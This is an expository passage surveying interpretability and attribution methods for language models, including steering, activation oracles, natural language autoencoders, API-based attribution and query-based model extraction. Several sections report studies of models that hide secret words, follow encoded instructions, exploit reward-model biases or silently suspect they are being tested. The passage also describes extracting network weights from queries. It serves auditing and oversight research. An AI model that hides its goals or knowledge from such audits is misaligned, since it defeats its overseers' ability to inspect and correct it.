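To make a steering vector, an analyst runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one property, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The analyst then multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activation at one or more layers while the model processes a new input. For example, if adding the plural average minus the singular average changes "is" to "are" in the output, then moving the activation in that direction can change the verb.

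Steering needs no training, only some contrasting prompts, but the analyst must be able to overwrite activations. Success shows what the direction can make the model do, but not that the model normally moves in that direction when it chooses a verb. A large steering strength can also produce activations that no real input would. Steering with a random vector of the same length is a useful control.

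### Models that describe activations

The newest of these methods trains a second language model to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study and train it to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

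h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Training uses about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review is positive or which words came next. It takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, in which a model secretly followed encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than a black-box method, which uses no activations and has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

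An oracle can also guess from the wording of the question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this because they take no question as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an NLA built from two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, cut off at the layer the activation came from, predicts the activation from the description alone. Gradients can't pass through the sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions have 60% to 80% less error than always guessing the average activation.

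Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to rebuild much of the activation, but individual statements in the description can be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. In a synthetic setting with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes, because reconstruction was only slightly worse when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But that test could miss a consistent substitution, such as "king" for "queen", because translation would preserve it.

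A description can also single out an activation without being very informative about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, used descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

#### Does the description add anything to the text?

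A describing model might reconstruct the words around the activation and infer its answer from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this "text inversion" as one reason such models are hard to evaluate, since an outsider with the transcript could make the same inference. A test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out text inversion in one setting. Three fine-tuned versions of the same model, each hiding a different word, processed identical text, and the describing model gave a different answer for each.

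*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a model's accuracy when given a text with its accuracy when given descriptions of its own activations on that text. Qwen3-8B classified the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. It received either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions. The model had therefore computed information about the author that its answers from the text didn't reflect, although a stronger model might have inferred the same information from the text.

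Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a more consequential case, in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

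Nobody can check these results against what the model "believed", so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Adding a steering vector that represents being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. These results support using the rate for comparisons, but the rate does not measure how confident the model was. On a blackmail scenario, sampling 50 tokens failed to pick up suspicions that the model had written out.

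An API user could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work too, but the question could lead the model to an inference it hadn't already made, and its answer might not be honest.

### Readable but unused

A network can hold information that it never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x) and outputs

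0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Probes on h₁ and h₃ both recover x perfectly, but the output depends entirely on h₃ and not at all on h₁. We can't tell this difference from the activations alone.

An intervention can test whether a model's output depends on an internal value. With x = 1, replacing h₃ with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, while replacing h₁ in the same way changes nothing. Interventions can also test text descriptions of activations. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. However, the experiment was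 fragile, and the original behaviour did not replicate on Anthropic's public API.

In a real model, a concept rarely sits in a single number. Analysts therefore patch along a direction v of length 1, which changes the activation a to

a + ((a′ − a)·v) v,

where a′ is the activation on the other input. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by gradient descent, choosing the direction whose patch best produces the desired output.

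### A direction the model does not use

Patching along a direction can mislead even in the toy network. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁, which doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which is always 0. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. By this test, v appears to carry x. But the patch works only because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ is connected to the output. The patch gives h₂ a value it never has in normal use, which activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

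They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used DAS to learn a direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction reduced the score gap between the right and the wrong name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, patching reduced the gap by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the gap by 8%. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

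In contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. Without the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read, it still reduced the gap by 127.5%. The dispute is therefore about how to validate a direction, and Makelov and colleagues do not claim that every learned direction is an illusion.

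#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network. Removing the part of h₃ that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. The definition of patching requires rescaling the vector to length 1, and then it moves the output all the way to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because only one direction in the toy network reaches the output. The toy example shows how a dormant pathway works, but not whether the test detects one.

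Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward layer flipped the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that moves the scores halfway matters. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts in that experiment, so it may have just learned to produce the other answer.

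If such pathways are real, Wu and colleagues would call them latent causal structure. That name is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a model could be made to do, but the pathways would still mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

#### Comparing the part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace much of the problem to how DAS learns. Split the change δ between two activations into a part along v and the rest. To first order, their effects add up:

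∇M · δ = ∇M · δ_v + ∇M · δ_rest.

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. The usual training objective for DAS favours such directions because it rewards larger effects. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. In tests across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of the whole activation.

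They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation alongside that of any learned direction. This comparison would have exposed the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, but not the toy network, whose direction has exactly the same effect as all three hidden values together. Passing this check is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim about normal use.

### What the methods need besides weights

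An analyst with open weights can read a model's activations, but still needs labeled examples to train a probe. It is easy to label whether a sentence has a plural subject, but hard to label whether the model represents its input as a test.

SAEs and verbalizers also have to be trained for a particular model and layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent a day and a half on 16 GPUs on the reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions include. In a model trained to exploit known biases in its reward system, a verbalizer near the middle layer mentioned reward-model bias, while one at two-thirds of the depth mentioned only individual biases. Some of this training can be reused.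 *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of four models without retraining them, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

Probes, steering vectors and DAS also require a hypothesis in advance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that DAS starts from a proposed algorithm and searches for activations that match its variables, and that the number of possible algorithms is vast. SAEs and NLAs let the analyst form a hypothesis after reading their output, but that hypothesis still needs a test. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and confirmed this by finding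 translated prompts paired with untranslated answers in the training data. An outsider with only the weights would not have had that data.

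## How much of a gradient-based explanation can API queries replace?

An API user can edit the prompt and see how the answer changes, but can't read or change activations. If prompts were made of continuous numbers, the user could estimate the gradient from such edits alone.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The simplest estimate is a finite difference. To find how fast f changes with its i-th input, evaluate f at x, then again with a small amount h added to that input:

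∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The evaluation at x serves for every input, so a gradient in d dimensions takes d + 1 evaluations. For f = x²y at x = 3 and y = 2, with h = 0.01, the three values are 18, 18.1202 and 18.09. The estimates are 12.02 and 9, and the true values are 12 and 9. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,529 evaluations, where backpropagation needs one backward pass.

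Dividing by a small h magnifies any error in the outputs. If the service rounds its outputs to one decimal place, both changed values become 18.1 and both estimates become 10, so the two inputs look equally important. A larger h reduces this problem but makes the estimate less accurate where f curves.

Another approach changes all the inputs at once. Draw a vector u whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and compute

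g = u · (f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h.

For small h, the average of g over many draws is the gradient. One draw takes two evaluations, but its expected squared error is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, and averaging m draws divides that error by m. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 draws still leave an error about as large as the gradient. Finite differences would use the same number of evaluations and have almost no error. Random directions are more useful for optimisation, where many rough steps can together produce a good result.

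Querying a model at larger random shifts of the input can estimate a smoothed gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at randomly shifted inputs, with C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at such inputs. It proves that they give the same explanation in expectation if the shifts come from the same normal distribution. For f = x² at x = 3, with a standard normal shift u, the average of the output times the shift, (3 + u)²·u, is 6, which is also the derivative. Enough queries can therefore fully replace this kind of gradient if the service accepts continuous inputs such as pixel values.

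### Why text has no small changes

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, define a token's sensitivity as the change in the distribution of answers divided by the size of the change to the token, as that size approaches zero. They point out that a text API can't supply this limit because any edit replaces whole tokens. Even if an API accepted embeddings, finite differences would be impractical because they require changing each input number separately, and a 1,000-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has about 4.1 million of them.

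The user can delete a piece of text, mask it with a placeholder or replace it, and each tests something different. Deleting "keys" from the cabinet sentence leaves "The to the cabinet", and the model's response to the broken grammar may be poor evidence of the word's role. A placeholder keeps the sentence's structure, but the model may treat it as a blank to fill in. When the user replaces a word, the choice of new word determines what the test measures, as in activation patching. Deleting whole sentences or documents usually leaves readable text, so many methods for closed models use these larger spans.

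### Removing one span at a time

Leave-one-out removes each span in turn and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of span sᵢ as

log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without sᵢ),

where R is the response and C is the full context. If removing a document lowers the probability of the response from 0.9 to 0.3, the document's score is log 3 ≈ 1.1. Scoring every span takes one run for each, plus one for the full context.

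Leave-one-out tests inputs much as activation patching tests components, by changing one at a time and measuring how the output changes. Both methods can detect an effect even where the gradient is close to zero, but they can miss one when there is redundancy. If two documents give the same date, for example, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both documents score close to zero.

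Removing larger blocks first saves runs. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that a paragraph's score was close to the sum of its sentences' scores (r = 0.97). Suppose a prompt has 200 sentences in 20 paragraphs of ten. Testing the paragraphs takes 21 runs. Keeping the two highest-scoring paragraphs and testing their sentences in the shortened prompt takes another 21, for a total of 42 instead of 201.

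The formula also requires the probability of the original response under the edited prompt, but an API may report probabilities only for the text it has just generated. That is enough for a one-word answer if the word is still among the alternatives the API reports. With a longer answer, the model may change the wording after the prompt is edited, and the API then returns probabilities for the new wording instead of the original.

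### Removing many spans at once

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random combinations of spans and fits a simple model to the results. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences. The method deletes up to 1,000 random combinations of sentences from the prompt and scores how well each shortened prompt preserves one chosen sentence of the original answer. If the API returns log-probabilities, the score is the likelihood of that sentence under the shortened prompt. If it returns only text, the model writes a new answer, and BERTScore, a measure of similarity between words in context, compares it with the chosen sentence.

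The last step is a weighted linear regression of these results on the zeros and ones, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Each coefficient is the importance of one sentence. The regression gives more weight to prompts closer to the original. In a 16-sentence prompt, a version missing one sentence gets a weight of 0.98, one missing eight gets 0.25 and one missing twelve gets 0.02. A linear model assumes that the sentences' effects add up, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only together.

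Shapley values, from game theory, handle combinations of spans by averaging over them. Starting from an empty prompt, we add the spans one at a time in a random order and record how much each one changes the result. A span's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If either of two documents is enough for the answer, whichever comes first gets full credit, so each averages ½. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for long prompts, uses this property to prove that a relevant text gets a positive value both when any one of several texts is enough and when the answer needs all of them.

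With 200 spans there are far too many orders to try them all, so analysts sample orders at random. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described this sampling in 2009, and TokenSHAP (2024) applied it to language models. *SkillShapley* (2026), which cites both, scores the steps in an agent's instructions. Sampling 100 orders takes 19,902 calls, 199 for each order plus two for the empty and full prompts, which all orders share.

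*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some defining properties of Shapley values hold for deterministic models but can fail when the model samples a new answer for each query. For example, two identical documents should get identical scores, but random differences between the sampled answers can make their scores differ.

### Deletion and gradients on the same model

If deleting a sentence were a good substitute for computing a gradient, the two methods should pick out similar sentences. Rezaee and colleagues made this comparison with open weights on WikiBio, where the model writes a short biography from a list of facts about a person. They checked how often a method's top sentence had one of the two highest leave-one-out (deletion) scores. This happened 76% of the time for LIME with log-probabilities, 49% for GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and 25% for the gradient multiplied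 by the embedding. The last figure is not far above the roughly 13% that random choice would give with 15 sentences.

Deletion therefore does not reproduce a gradient ranking. This is more of a problem for gradients than for deletion if the goal is to learn what the model would have written without a sentence, because removing the sentence tests that directly.

### The cost when an API returns only text

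Suppose an auditor wants to know which of a prompt's 200 spans affect the probability that the answer contains a particular word. Leave-one-out takes 201 calls if the API returns exact log-probabilities, but if it returns only text, the auditor has to estimate each probability by counting how often the word appears in sampled answers.

If the probability is near 0.5 and the auditor draws n answers from each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is

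√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n).

For a shift of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, each prompt needs 5,000 calls, or 1,005,000 calls for all 201 prompts. Even then, a true shift of exactly 0.02 would pass the two-standard-error threshold only half the time, and about nine of 200 irrelevant spans would pass it by chance.

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.2 takes only 50 answers per prompt, or about 10,000 calls in all. The auditor can save calls by drawing more answers from the unedited prompt, which every comparison uses, and fewer from each edited one. With about 37,900 answers from the unedited prompt and 2,680 from each edited one, the total for a shift of 0.02 falls to about 573,000 calls.

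Removing a random half of the spans each time saves far more calls. Across 10,000 such prompts with one answer each, every span is present in about half, so the same 10,000 answers can be used to estimate the effects of all 200 spans. But the result is a span's average effect when half of the other text is missing, which equals the leave-one-out effect only if the spans' effects are additive. Removing a tenth of the spans each time stays closer to the original prompt but takes about 28,000 calls.

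| Method, for 200 spans | Calls with exact log-probabilities | Calls with text only, for a shift of 0.02 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 1,005,000 | The effect of removing a span from the full prompt |
| Leave-one-out, paragraphs first | 42 | 210,000 | The effect of removing a span from a shortened prompt |
| Random halves and a linear fit | 201 or more | 10,000 | The average effect with half of the other spans missing |
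| Shapley sampling | 19,902 for 100 orders | About 1,000,000 | The average effect over all orders of adding the spans |

### Swapping words for similar ones

Rauba and colleagues query the closed model directly, using only text. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces each word with the words closest to it in meaning. In a prompt about insider trading, "defendant" becomes "accused", "respondent" or "litigant". GPT-4 suggests the replacements, and the researchers found that it worked better than an older word-embedding tool.

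For the original prompt and each edited one, the method draws 40 answers by default and turns each answer into an embedding. It then compares the two sets of answers by their energy distance, 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the edited one, and B and C are the average distances within each set. The distance is zero if the two sets are alike. To get a p-value, the method shuffles the answers between the sets 500 times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the actual one. It averages the distances and p-values over a word's replacements.

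The result describes the closed model itself, because every answer comes from it. However, the score measures the effect of swapping a word rather than a gradient, because the published algorithm leaves out the definition's division by the size of the change to the word. Averaging p-values can also hide an effect. If one replacement gives a p-value of 0.001 and two others give 0.5, the average is 0.33.

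Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with a contract and a patient's medical notes. They don't compare its results with known correct answers, which they say don't exist for this task. In the medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they concluded that the model was stable. This is weak evidence of stability, because a sample of 40 answers per prompt could easily miss a clinically important shift. For a yes-or-no property that appears in about half the answers, two standard errors on the difference between two prompts would be about 22 percentage points, though the method uses more information from each answer than a yes or no. Even with only 40 answers per prompt, testing three replacements for each word of a 200-word prompt would take about 24,000 calls.

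### Using an open model as a stand-in

A surrogate model avoids most of these calls. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model GPT-4o-mini once, then gives that model's answer to an open model, Qwen-8B. It removes different parts of the question and measures the probability Qwen assigns to that answer each time. As in LIME, a weighted linear fit turns these measurements into scores, with weights that depend on how similar each altered question is to the original in Qwen's embeddings. Because the final scores are absolute values, a sentence that supports the answer can get the same score as one that counts against it.

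Picov and Goru tested RoPE-LIME on 50 multiple-choice questions in which they had marked the five most influential words by hand. They compared it with gSMILE, an earlier method that sends every altered question to the closed model and compares the resulting texts. Both methods used 60 altered versions of each question. RoPE-LIME had an average F1 score of 0.508, compared with 0.368 for gSMILE. F1 combines the share of a method's chosen words that were correct with the share of the marked words it found. RoPE-LIME's AUC was only 0.563, compared with 0.431 for gSMILE and 0.5 for guessing.

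On HotpotQA, Picov and Goru compared their scheme for choosing which sentences to remove with leave-one-out, scoring both against the sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. For questions with 9 to 11 sentences, their scheme had an F1 score of 0.455, and leave-one-out had 0.272. The comparison favours their scheme somewhat, because they tried several settings and reported the best one for each length.

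All of RoPE-LIME's scores come from Qwen's probabilities, so the method explains how Qwen connects the answer to the question. The human labels show which text ought to matter. If GPT-4o-mini had answered from memory instead of using the documents, Qwen would probably still have assigned the answer a higher probability with the supporting sentence in place, and RoPE-LIME would have highlighted that sentence. Determining whether GPT-4o-mini used the documents would require editing its prompt, and Picov and Goru don't report such a test.

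#### When do two models rely on the same text?

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel give the best evidence in favour of surrogates. They had smaller Llama models score answers from Llama 3.1 70B, and used the results to calculate leave-one-out scores for sentences in HotpotQA. These scores had a correlation with the 70B model's own scores of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

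Rauba and colleagues found much less agreement. Across seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the rank correlations between the models' word sensitivities ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI, was only 0.14. Some of this disagreement may come from small-sample noise, which lowers correlations.

The tasks also differ. The Llama models came from related families, scored the same fixed answer and worked on questions where a few sentences contain the facts, so most competent readers would choose the same sentences. In Rauba and colleagues' test, each model wrote its own answers and the edits were to single words, so the models had more room to behave differently. Surrogates are therefore most reliable where the text makes clear what should matter, and less reliable for finding a closed model's peculiarities, such as an undue reaction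 to a person's name. If the closed model uses hidden reasoning before it answers, a surrogate that scores only the final answer also skips those steps.

#### Gradients from the stand-in

An auditor can compute gradients on an open model that stands in for the closed one. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run on the closed model GPT-4.1. Suppose an agent cancels a flight and an auditor asks where the reservation number came from. The method writes an alternative action that doesn't commit to that number and uses a small open model to choose between the two actions. It then takes the gradient of the model's preference with respect to each token in the agent's history, giving extra weight to tokens related to the auditor's question.

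The gradient method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes on average. On 1,041 test questions, the gradient method with the 2-billion-parameter model Granite ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, against 32% for leave-one-out. With another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out did better, at 45% against 38%. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the gradient method used the auditor's question.

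Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues say their method traces evidence in the visible history, not causes inside the acting model. One of their results supports this: on runs by open models, some stand-in models found the annotated sources better than the model that had taken the action. This makes sense if the task is to read a transcript carefully, but would be surprising if the annotations recorded what caused the action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60% of the sources right just by reading the history, and a combination of three small models got 64%.

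### Training a surrogate on the closed model's answers

Rezaee and colleagues collect 20,000 prompts and responses from the target and use them to train a surrogate. The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that gives each prompt–response pair a single number. Training lowers this number for real pairs and raises it for mismatched ones, such as a prompt with part of another prompt's answer. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to choose a few prompt sentences so that they fit a given answer sentence well and the remaining sentences fit it badly.

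After training, the interpreter needs no more calls to the target. LIME uses 1,000 calls for each prompt in this comparison, so after 20 prompts it has used as many calls as the interpreter's training did (20,000). The surrogate has to be trained separately for each target and kind of task.

This surrogate approximates the closed model better than an unrelated Qwen model does, but it mainly learns which sentences tend to go together. A prompt sentence can share a topic with an answer without having influenced it. The method partly addresses this by occasionally sending the closed model a prompt containing only the chosen sentences and training the energy model on the new answer.

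They tested how the chosen sentences affected the behaviour of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran each model with only those sentences, then without them, and measured how well each run preserved the original answer sentence. The table shows the difference between the two scores for Llama on WikiBio; higher is better.

| How the sentences were chosen | Logical entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-probability |
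|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME with text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and answer | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues use entailment, or whether the new text implies the old sentence, as their main measure. The surrogate comes close to LIME on entailment, but simple word matching beats the surrogate by a wide margin on the other two measures. Rezaee and colleagues attribute word matching's lead to verbatim overlap, which is plausible when the task is to turn a list of facts into a paragraph. But the surrogate's advantage over word matching still depends on the choice of measure. LIME scored 0.149 on entailment with log-probabilities and only slightly less with text alone, so lacking log-probabilities makes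 little difference when the effects are large.

For GPT-4o-mini, the only closed target model, Rezaee and colleagues report only how often the surrogate agreed with other language models about which sentences were important. The surrogate's top sentence was among the other models' top choices 64% to 75% of the time, which shows that the explanations are plausible by those models' judgments. The entailment test needs only text, so it would have worked on GPT-4o-mini too.

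An auditor can also use a surrogate to shortlist spans and then test them on the closed model. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's experiments, the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that most affected the 70-billion-parameter model. Testing ten spans and the unedited prompt takes 55,000 calls to detect a shift of 0.02, or 550 to detect a shift of 0.2. These calls show whether the shortlisted spans affect the closed model, but they can't find spans that affect only the closed model and not the surrogate.

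## Can enough queries reveal a model's internal components?

Editing prompts can show which parts of an input affect the model's output. For queries to also show which neurons or attention heads matter, the observations must be compatible with only one answer to that question, a condition called *identifiability*. A short argument suggests that this condition is not met, but the argument has exceptions.

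### Why outputs are not enough

Let f be the function that gives a model's output for each input, or the probabilities of its possible outputs if the model samples them. Each query reveals something about f at one input, so even unlimited queries can reveal only f. This assumes that nothing leaks by another route, such as response time.

The next premise is that different networks can compute the same function. Since relu replaces negative numbers with 0, for every x

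relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

One network can compute f(x) = x as relu(x) − relu(−x), using two hidden units, while another passes x straight to the output. Both return the same output for every input, so they can't be distinguished by queries.

The last premise is that a component's importance depends on the network, not just on f. In the network with two hidden units, removing relu(x) changes the output for x = 3 from 3 to 0, and removing relu(−x) also changes the output for x = −3 to 0. The other network has no hidden units to remove. Queries alone therefore can't determine which components matter.

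Even when the architecture is known, queries can't always reveal how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units that both compute relu(x). The first network outputs the first unit and ignores the second, while the second network outputs the average of the two. Both networks compute the same function, so queries can't distinguish them, but removing the first unit reduces the output to zero in the first network and halves it in the second.

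The argument is valid, but queries can still establish any internal property shared by every network that could have produced the outputs. If an outsider knows enough about the model that only one network fits the outputs, queries can establish all of its internals.

An outsider can also guess at a closed model's components from open models of a similar design. If the open models have attention heads that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the closed model probably has them too. But the evidence for such heads comes from the open models, and queries to the closed one could show only that it makes the verb agree with the subject.

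### Recovering small ReLU networks

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two ways to change the parameters of any ReLU network without changing the function it computes. One is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

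Reordering and rescaling neurons leaves most measures of importance unchanged. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation and halves the gradient for that activation, so their product, which attribution patching uses, stays the same. The effect of removing the neuron also stays the same. The length of the gradient changes, so a sensitivity score based only on length depends on a scale that can't be determined from queries. Except for such scores, recovering the weights up to reordering and rescaling would be enough to measure importance.

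Enough queries can often reveal a small network's internal components. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces that join where a neuron switches on or off. The position of a join and the change in slope there depend on that neuron's weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proved that these joins often determine a deep network's weights, up to reordering and rescaling. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) is an exception because both neurons switch at 0 and their changes in slope cancel, leaving a straight line.

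*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how to recover a network's weights in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially. Its example network had eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. The analysis assumed infinite-precision arithmetic and arbitrarily precise outputs. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), reported successes on deeper networks also assumed that an earlier step of the recovery had succeeded, but that step did not work in deep layers. At that point, no method could efficiently recover weights beyond the third hidden layer.

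Recovery is harder when a classifier returns only a label, such as "dog". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed that recovery takes polynomial time in this case too, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete recoveries of networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, except for neurons that never or almost never switch on. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. A neuron that never switches on has no effect, but one that almost never does could determine the label on rare inputs, which a random test would probably miss.

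Agreement between two networks' outputs is weak evidence about their internal components. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that matching predictions do not identify a network's parameters. In their largest ReLU network, they recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer, even with access to gradients, hidden activations and the network's own parameters.

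For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the theory covers only very simple cases. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that exact outputs are enough to build a copy of a one-layer ReLU transformer. The copy computes the same function as the original, but the same components don't necessarily matter in both. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) also studies a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications for deployed models.

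### What gradient queries add

A provider could explain a model's output by returning its gradient with respect to the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied how quickly these gradients would reveal the model. The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x is w everywhere, so a single query reveals all the weights. Learning the weights from output values alone takes d queries, one for each input dimension.

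They then considered networks with one hidden layer of h neurons,

f(x) = Σ wᵢ relu(Aᵢ·x),

where Aᵢ lists the incoming weights of neuron i and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. The gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and then it jumps by wᵢAᵢ. For example, the gradient of 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂) is (2, 3) when both inputs are positive and (0, 3) when only x₂ is. The difference, (2, 0), contains the weights of the neuron that switched off.

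Milli and colleagues proved that about h log h gradient queries are enough to recover the network's h neurons, while at least about d·h value queries are needed, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, this is roughly 460 gradient queries compared with 100,000 value queries, ignoring constant factors. They warn that a company offering gradient-based explanations would effectively give away its model.

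Gradient queries are faster, but they can't distinguish networks that compute the same function f, because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on f. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so both have a slope of 1, although relu itself has no slope at 0. Milli and colleagues' theorem excludes this example by requiring the lists Aᵢ to be linearly independent, which also means the network can't have more hidden neurons than inputs. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to internal activations, so those gradients depend on the network itself.

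### What the scores of commercial models revealed

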